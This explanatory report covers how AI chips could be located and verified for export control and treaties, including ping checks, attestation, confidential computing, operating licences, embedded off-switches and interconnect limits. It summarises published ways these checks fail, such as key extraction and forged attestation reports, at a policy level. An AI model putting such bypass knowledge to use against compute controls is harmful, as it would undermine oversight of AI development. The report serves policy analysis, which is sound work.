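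According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in optical fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. Even at that accuracy, pings cannot reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

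A ping that relies on a stored key locates the device that holds the key, which may not be the chip. Someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key and put it in a computer in a permitted country, and that computer would then answer every ping correctly. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but an export regulator would have to distinguish among hundreds of thousands of chips, many of the same model.

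### Pings compared with other methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, judges location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. None of the others is secure enough, and some are also too imprecise or too hard to verify.

The table applies the four criteria to the main options. Its details on GPS come from IAPS, and its details on inspections and records come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

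| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | The landmark measures the time and checks the signature itself | About 32 km at best, often hundreds of km | Delay cannot make a chip look nearer, but a stolen key can | Automatic whenever the chip is online |
| Physical inspection | An inspector sees the chip and its serial number | The exact rack | Staff can stage a visit with fake equipment | Each visit costs time and money |
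| GPS | The verifier relies on the position the device reports | 3 to 100 m in most cases, but unreliable indoors | Faking a signal can cost as little as $200 | Automatic where there is a signal |
| Inventory records | The verifier relies on the owner's documents | The exact site, if the records are true | Owners and resellers can forge documents | Cheap, and software can do much of the review |

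Of the two automatic methods, GPS is the worse choice here, even though it is far more precise. It can be accurate to three metres, but the chip's owner can fake the position, and data centres tend to block the satellite signals.

Physical inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers took the place of servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check on arrival that the company's representatives match the credentials it submitted beforehand, test that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Requiring each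 chip to sign a challenge would also help, because a replica has no key to sign it with.

The two reports disagree about how well it works to have owners send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips as highly effective, though nobody uses such requests for export control yet. CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than pings. Both reports favour combining methods, with pings as the routine check and inspectors following up anomalies.

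### Cost and the recommended design

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure now looks too low for a worldwide system. Transformer cites a separate IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, could reduce that cost.

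CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and compared the number of diverted chips that pings and physical inspections would be expected to detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario. The result supports using pings as the routine check, although a simulation cannot establish how smugglers would actually respond.

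The US administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year. Even the highest estimate of the landmarks' cost is under 3% of that, but the money also has to cover the people who act on the results. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the full sum would close the agency's resource gap, and they favour methods that private companies can largely carry out.

CSET recommends a centralised design, in which one body would know where each chip is supposed to be and would verify its location even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. At first BIS would let companies choose their own methods, and after a trial period it could mandate the best ones.

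Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, when the chips are switched off and cannot respond to a ping. Central responsibility matters because nobody will notice that a particular chip has failed to check in from Malaysia, for example, unless they were expecting it to. With a central register, investigators can treat the missing reply as a lead.

CSET cautiously favours location verification. Its researchers expect it to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they consider it impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. They also write that significant shortcomings have "received insufficient attention to date". Besides the coarse accuracy, Voltgrid's account lists the risk that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

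Even a ping that located a chip perfectly would not reveal whether someone was renting it remotely. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) also raises this objection. Avellar and Grunewald treat checks on cloud customers as a separate kind of verification with its own audits.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install to monitor how their chips are performing across data centres. It can also help locate the chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

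On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company said that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number.

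Voltgrid News reports that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. It also reports Nvidia's statement that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the generations after the H100. The demonstration on H100s suggests that this limit comes from the product, not the older hardware.

Nvidia has published no figures for how accurately Fleet Intelligence locates a chip or how well it withstands a dishonest operator. Nvidia both sells the chips and supplies the tool, which runs on the customer's premises, whereas CSET wants a third party in charge. Fleet Intelligence may be good enough for an honest cloud company that wants to pass an audit. But a smuggler's customer would not install it, and no one would notice unless the sale were conditional on regular reports.

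### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended text in March 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of that text. Rehman has no legal training, so the quotations are more useful than the commentary. They set out this timetable:

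- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. The original bill allowed 180 days.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule that BIS receives a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or there is evidence of tampering.
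- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years in which it may require them.

The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Options include pings and periodic on-site audits or inventories. Supporters point out that audits would suit sites with no outside network connection, where pings cannot work. Rehman says the Commerce Department would decide which option applies, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as leaving the choice mainly to companies.

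The options differ greatly in strength. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them, and the Super Micro case shows how effective preparation can be. The reporting rule is better designed because it applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in order, which matches the one-sided evidence that pings provide. The requirement itself covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it appears to leave out chips already abroad that stay with their owners.

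The bill excludes kill switches, which would let someone shut a chip down remotely, and geofencing, which would stop it working outside a permitted area. A failed check would therefore lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, but the chip would keep working.

Congressional negotiators are considering whether to include the bill in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this route is preventing a proper debate. If the committee's version became law this month, the first requirement would take effect by December 2027.

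The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

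Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, since he supports the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's announcement 18 days later is stronger evidence, because a company that requires customers to run a location tool can hardly consider a basic location check infeasible. It is harder to know whether such a check would withstand a determined smuggler, and "untested" is largely fair on that point.

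### Objections about security and trust

In late July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that the meeting also concerned American efforts to track chips. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contained no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches. It urged American policymakers not to require either and, according to the Taipei Times (2025), said they would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors.

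A ping check needs neither feature. The chip signs a random number and returns it. This reveals to the landmark only the chip's identity and rough location. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the software would not reveal what models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and that chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power consumption and temperature. IAPS says the method lets owners make checkable claims about their chips but does not let anyone monitor them unilaterally, because the owner can always decline to answer. Under the bill, though, a refusal would be a reason for a report to BIS.

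This is a better answer to the specific charge of a kill switch than to the general worry about security. R Street argues that the bill would create a new "attack surface", meaning more places where an intruder could try to break in. How much it would add depends on the design. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key, so a ping system could reuse a function that customers have already accepted. New firmware could still contain mistakes, and a central register of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for spies.

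The commercial objection is that foreign buyers may distrust any chip with a tracking function required by Washington, whatever the function does, and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The Center for AI Safety replies that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which also pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve them and accept more smuggling. Neither side has measured how many buyers would switch. The H20 dispute does show that distrust can arise before a tracking law passes, since Beijing summoned Nvidia when the requirement was still only a proposal.

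## Proving which software and model a chip runs

A chip that answers a location ping proves only that it holds a certain secret key. It can use the same kind of key to sign a report on the software it has loaded. If that software records which model it is serving, a verifier can check which model is running without seeing the model's weights.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

An attestation report is the end of a chain that begins in the factory:

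1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot refuses any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.
3. Before each further piece of software runs, the software already running computes its hash and adds it to a record. The finished record is the measurement.
4. The verifier sends a new random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it together with the measurement.
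5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.

The attestation report shows a remote verifier which firmware version started. The version matters because an old release can have both a valid signature and a known flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse firmware whose version number is below a value stored in the chip's secure memory.

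The approved measurements in step 5 normally come from the manufacturer. That is reasonable when a regulator checks a cloud company, but under a treaty the chip's designer may be on the prover's side. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce the measurements together by simulating a compliant start-up in an environment that keeps the prover's code secret. A deeper problem is that the only evidence about the first firmware to run comes from that firmware, so malicious firmware might hide what it does. To rule this out, inspectors may have to take sample chips apart layer by layer and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

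### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment is meant to stop a machine's operator from reading or altering data while the software runs, which attestation alone doesn't do. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and is designed to detect tampering. A developer could load model weights and an auditor could load test questions without either being able to read the other's data.

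The industry calls this way of running work confidential computing. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the setup. The host processor runs a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system inside protected memory. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report. It releases the session keys only after the whole attestation chain has been verified, and from then on data is encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU. A remote verifier needs attestation reports from both the processor and the GPU.

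This secrecy can interfere with other checks. Nvidia turns off detailed performance profiling in confidential mode so that the profiler cannot leak protected data. A monitoring device on the cables between chips would capture only encrypted traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a device limited access to the keys, or testing confidential computing on a small fraction of the hardware and leaving it off in regular operation.

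### From one GPU to a rack

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) reported that confidential computing did not yet support multiple GPUs. A single H100 holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so the largest models could not run under confidential computing.

Blackwell chips remove that limit by also encrypting the fast links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran models on a machine with eight Blackwell B200s, which together can hold about 730 billion weights at two bytes each. They ran every workload on it twice, once with confidential computing and once without.

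| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, software patched for confidential mode | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, 229-billion-weight model | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs do their arithmetic as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each command from the host processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, but patched software avoids this delay by bundling commands. Encryption also makes GPUs exchange results roughly 10% more slowly, and no patch removes that slowdown. Training slows down more because its chips exchange results so heavily. If the same slowdown held across a large cluster, the 29-day run to 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier would take 32 or 33 days.

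Asad and Grunseid's result may not hold across multiple machines, because they tested only one and expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect with low overhead. They also assumed the protection was secure and measured only its overhead.

Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so, and Nvidia says the system's chips are in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance across the rack close to that of unencrypted processing. Protection is therefore no longer limited to a single GPU, and a rack is enough to serve a very large model. But a training cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks, and a verifier would also need evidence about the connections between them.

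Chips older than Hopper have no such mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a partial substitute in which a protected host processor keeps the model and sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU. The processor repeats a random sample of the GPU's calculations to catch false results.

### Checking a deployment against an evaluated model

Suppose a regulator has evaluated a chatbot and approved it for release, and wants to know six months later whether the company still serves the same model. The check could run as follows:

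1. After the evaluation, the regulator publishes a signed manifest. It contains the hashes of the weights, the serving software, the hidden instructions and the security settings.
2. When a server starts, the processor measures the serving software. That software computes the hash of the weights as it loads them.
3. The regulator sends a random number to a server of its choice. The server returns its signed reports, including the hash of the weights.
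4. The regulator checks the signatures, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the keys, and compares each hash with the manifest.

Several research designs contain parts of this procedure. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a public agency signs the manifest when it adopts a policy and records the manifest in a transparency log, a public record that makes later changes visible. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and attaches the hash to every later answer, which avoids hashing hundreds of gigabytes for each question.

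Step 2 works only if the serving software correctly reports which weights it loaded, because the hardware attests to the software, not the weights. A program that loaded one model and reported the hash of another would still pass if its own measurement were on the approved list. The regulator therefore has to inspect the serving software before approving it and again after every update, since any change alters the measurement.

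If everything matches, the regulator knows that a genuine chip started the approved software and that this software loaded the approved weights. This holds only if nobody has stolen the chip's key. It leaves several questions open:

- **What the model will do.** *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, puts the limit briefly: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The same is true of weights, since a matching hash identifies a model without showing that it is safe.
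- **What other chips run.** The company could keep a few compliant servers for the regulator and send its customers to others.
- **Which machine is answering.** SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. It found that a user can receive a genuine report from one machine while the connection leads to another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

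Schnabl and colleagues address part of the second problem. In their design, each reply to a user comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the model's audit result. An inspector posing as an ordinary customer could then test the same service that customers receive. A later section covers statistical tests of the answers, which need no cooperation from the server's operator.

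Their design also helps with rounded models, whose hashes differ from the original's. A trusted execution environment rounds the model and signs a statement that the model with the new hash was made from the one with the original hash. The regulator still has to decide whether the rounded model is close enough to the one it tested.

Large AI companies do not yet offer customers proof of which software and model a chip is running. Ansari found in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference, and that Google offered confidential machines for developers' own work but not for its Gemini service. Ansari thinks companies could meet a legal requirement to provide this proof within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

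### Working prototypes of attested audits

Schnabl and colleagues built their audit system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to four bits each, and asked it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

The enclave barely affected the model's accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% inside the enclave and 52.6% on a similar machine without one. An unrounded copy on a GPU scored 58.9%, so rounding and other differences in the set-up affected the score more than the enclave did. The enclave was much slower and more expensive than the GPU, producing 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12. Most of that 48-fold price ratio came from using an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61 without protection, about 22 times as much as the GPU.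 Adding the enclave slightly more than doubled the processor's price.

Later prototypes run on an H100 paired with an Intel processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation from audits to training, fine-tuning and chat sessions, and added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The main difficulty was the training data. Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the prover controls, and the training software reads records from it in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order, so *PAL\*M* hashes each record as the software reads it and combines the results in a way that ignores order. The final fingerprint therefore depends only on which records the software used.

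A verifier could use that fingerprint to confirm that a developer trained on the dataset it declared. Someone would still have to examine the data, perhaps with another attested program, to determine whether it contained anything forbidden.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses Article 57 of the EU AI Act, which requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing AI systems before they reach the market. KNOX runs an AI agent inside protected hardware, compares each action with a list of permitted ones, and signs a record of what it allowed or blocked. Several regulators can check the record independently. Producing the attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

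A language model checks whether an action complies with privacy law. The signed record therefore proves which model gave the verdict and what the verdict was, but the verdict may be wrong. The researchers also assumed that the agent's models came from trusted public sources, which a regulator could not assume about a company's secret model.

### Workload certificates

The audits above start with a model that someone has submitted for inspection, but a treaty verifier also has to detect jobs that the prover would rather not disclose. Baker and colleagues propose that approved system software on the accelerators and host processors produce a signed certificate for every job.

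When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and users' data. The system software then looks for signs that the declaration is true. In training, for example, the weights should be involved in the operations that combine updates across chips, and should be the main final output. Inspecting only what enters and leaves the cluster isn't enough, because a prover could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output.

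Next, the software checks the declared work against the rule, for instance by running a required safety evaluation. If that is impractical, the software can sign a log for the verifier to examine later on a trusted cluster. The first check serves subgoal 1A and the second serves 1B.

The prover might still run a forbidden job and withhold its certificate, a risk that subgoal 2A addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. A chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has produced, so that the verifier could tell if one were missing. It could also lose some functions unless the verifier confirmed receipt in time, which the next section discusses.

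Another remedy is to compare the chip-hours covered by certificates with the total available. A thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 650,000, the remaining 70,000 could supply about 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, ten times the level at which the draft treaty begins requiring approval. The gap is suspicious only if the verifier has good reason to think the chips were busy throughout, since repairs and idle time could also explain it.

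A prover could also build a cluster in which only some chips run the approved software. To prevent this, each chip would check its neighbours' credentials before working with them, or the host processor would list every chip in the certificate.

Checking the declaration is the weak point. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem, because nobody has shown how system software could reliably recognise what a program does when its author is trying to obscure it. Existing products do less. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using trusted execution environments on host processors to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record would help an honest developer prove what it did, but would not by itself reveal a second, secret run.

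### What physical access can undo

All of this depends on the signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which rely on the host processor's protected virtual machine as their trust anchor. Anyone who holds an extracted key can sign a report about software that never ran, so a valid signature no longer proves that the report came from a protected machine.

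Attackers could still forge attestation reports in 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged them on Intel's platform using a cheap device attached to a server. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that a malicious cloud host could forge AMD's reports.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 work by saying that their products' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) stated that the research did not change its position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. PAL\*M and KNOX also exclude physical attacks.

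The products' usual customers can reasonably trust the cloud company with the physical hardware. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly fears other customers, intruders and rogue administrators, and it can expect the cloud company to guard its own building. *AMD SEV-SNP* makes this assumption explicit. The design treats the cloud company as untrusted in running the server's software but relies on it not to attack the hardware in its building.

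In compliance verification, the prover owns the building that houses the chips, so a verifier has most reason to worry about physical tampering, which vendors exclude from their threat models. Attestation is still useful against a company that would have to involve its own technicians in tampering and risk one of them reporting it. When the prover is a state, a signed report is weak evidence without the tamper evidence described earlier.

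### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The most detailed list of what a stronger chip would need comes from work on preventing theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for protecting the weights of the most capable models. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. The document is a non-binding preliminary draft, written with input from AI companies.

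| Feature | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Root of trust | An identity key set at manufacture, in storage that the host processor cannot reach |
| Attestation | Signed evidence of firmware and settings, and chips that identify each other without the host's help |
| Signed code | A valid signature on every program the accelerator runs, as well as on its firmware |
| Isolation | Control by the accelerator itself over which of its memory the host can read |
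| Link encryption | Encryption of all data passing between chips |
| Tamper protection | Coverage of the computing cores and memory as well as the key storage, possibly with automatic erasure |

Current chips have weaknesses that match the attacks. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell depends on the host processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, so a compromised host can undermine the GPU's security. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require users to trust the host processor. They also want protection, which current products lack, against sequences of individually approved operations that together leak data.

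The standard would need changes before it could be used in a treaty. It assumes that the owner of the chips wants to keep them secure, but a treaty verifier has to consider that the owner may want to break in. It also lets the manufacturer decide which firmware is valid. A rival state might not accept that, so Baker and colleagues want a way to revoke a designer's signing authority.

New hardware features take years to develop, and chipmakers cannot add them to finished chips. The task force behind the standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it urges them to press chipmakers for these features while chip designs can still change.

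## Limits built into the chip

The checks described so far leave the response to people. Engineers have also designed chips that slow down or stop by themselves when a permission runs out or a computation breaks a rule. The Chip Security Act excludes kill switches, so these designs matter more for a treaty or a later law.

### Operating licences

O'Gara and colleagues compare an operating licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner gets another licence. A smuggled chip therefore stops being useful even if no one finds it. CNAS (2024), the think tank that published *Secure, Governable Chips*, called export enforcement an especially promising near-term use of such mechanisms.

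The most detailed version for existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only new firmware. Each licence is a small file, signed with the regulator's private key, that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. An A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, so this would last it just over eight days. The chip handles licences in five steps:

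1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence names this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any used before.
3. It stores the licence number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
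5. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1. If it finds no valid licence, it refuses all work and asks for one.

None of this needs an internet connection, and an owner could request licences by email. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies a similar scheme to AI agents, separates the slow decision to issue a licence from the fast metering on the chip, so a chip in the middle of a job never has to wait for the regulator.

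Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip is in use. The drawback is that the licence limits how long a chip runs but not what it does. About 1,500 H100s running at full speed on eight-day licences could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. To cap a training run, the regulator would still have to decide who gets licences, for how many chips and for what purpose.

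Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development. Only the chipmaker can sign new firmware, so nobody else can introduce the scheme alone. Owners of chips already sold would also have to install the firmware. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

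Memory limits how short the licences can be. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of the permanent memory that step 3 requires. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, licences must last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. A chip without enough memory could instead generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

The design is weakest against physical attacks on the meter, the stored licence numbers or the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because owners could exploit it indefinitely on any chip they declined to update. Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could prevent this by demanding an attestation that a chip has used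 its old licences before granting new ones.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance. This is gentler than a shutdown, but a large cluster could still do substantial training. Ten thousand unlicensed H100s would match the performance of a hundred licensed ones and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, though reaching 10²⁵ would take more than three years. The fallback is therefore safe only if the compute ceiling is high.

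In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) worked out with colleagues at Princeton how circuits could slow a chip. They simulated an A100 running language models and restricted different parts of its memory system. In the first phase of inference, the chip processes the user's question, and in the second it writes the answer one token at a time. Cutting the chip's shared cache, a small fast memory, to an eighth of its size slowed the first phase by 80% and the second by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the first phase by only 3% and the second by 80%. A throttle on inference therefore needs both restrictions.

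Each circuit takes at most about 10,000 flip-flops (cells that store one bit), a negligible addition to a GPU. In the first phase, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles of a cut. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last 57 microseconds. The paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is apparently a mistake.

An 80% cut still leaves 20 times the performance of RAND's fallback. Combining two restrictions usually helps less than expected, because once one is the bottleneck, the other has less effect. Ma and Forzani tested only inference and assumed that an attacker could not alter the chip's circuits. Their work shows that gradual throttling is cheap to build, but it does not settle who would trigger it or how well it would withstand attack in a government laboratory.

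### Two commercial precedents

Ansari notes that the RAND scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that uses licences to activate features already built into a processor. This is good evidence that a company can manufacture one chip and control its functions through licences afterwards. It is weaker evidence about security, because a state that could run a secret training programme by defeating an operating licence has more reason to try than a customer who could buy the locked feature.

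Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is less encouraging. In 2021 the company restricted mining speed on some of its graphics cards without slowing other uses, and miners found ways to restore full speed within about two years. Petrie considers an operating licence simpler to build because it treats all work alike and does not have to recognise mining. That removes one source of error, but owners still have an incentive to look for others, and a software method that one owner finds can spread to every chip of the same kind.

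### Thousands of switches in one chip

A single licence check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own licence check. Every block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
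2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, normally through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its part, and the chip produces faulty results.

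The default has to be off, because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. The blocks use public-key signatures, so they hold no secret for an attacker to extract.

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks take 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

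For designers, the effort of adding the blocks would be a bigger burden than the chip area they take up. Designers would have to fit the blocks around the chip's most time-critical circuits and make sure that a faulty block did not stop legitimate work. Each licence renewal would also create 160 kilobytes of traffic, based on ten thousand random numbers of 16 bytes each, although Petrie's own estimate is about 10 kilobytes. Operators of an isolated data centre may object to either amount, since stolen secrets could be encrypted and sent out disguised as random numbers.

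To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The redundancy looks valuable against that adversary because each chip would need thousands of precise alterations. It is less reassuring if the compute ceiling is so low that a hundred altered chips could exceed it.

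Redundancy also does not protect against a flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. A thief who stole the authoriser's private key could defeat every block that accepts it, and if someone destroyed all copies of the key, the chips would stop working permanently. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft, and keeping backups in several places would make it harder to destroy every copy. No silicon prototype exists to test any of this, and Ansari places such off-switches in the research stage.

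### Limits on the links between chips

Large training runs depend on fast links, so another approach is to leave each chip at full speed and restrict how it communicates. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency, BIS. It would hold traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorised group, called a pod. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours over Nvidia's NVLink. RAND's version is called the "Fixed Set":

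1. An approved party decides which chips belong to a pod.
2. Chips in the pod exchange data at full speed.
3. All their traffic with other chips is slow, so the owner cannot join many pods into one large training cluster.

Step 2 requires chips to recognise each other. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with encryption, giving only approved chips the keys to read the data.

The plan assumes that training needs a single fast network. *Agora* (2026) confirms this for conventional large-scale training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years to train if a developer moved the usual method to the internet unchanged, with uploads of about 60 megabits per second.

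Newer methods let each site train on its own for a while, then send a compressed summary of its changes. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet, with updates compressed more than 146-fold. At two bytes per weight, a full update would be 144 gigabytes and take 144 seconds to send over a 1-gigabyte-per-second link. The compressed update would take about one second.

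Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (0.25 to 0.63 gigabytes per second), which is slower than the BIS limit. A pod rule permits this arrangement of fast groups joined by slow connections, although it could make the pods much smaller than Google's sites.

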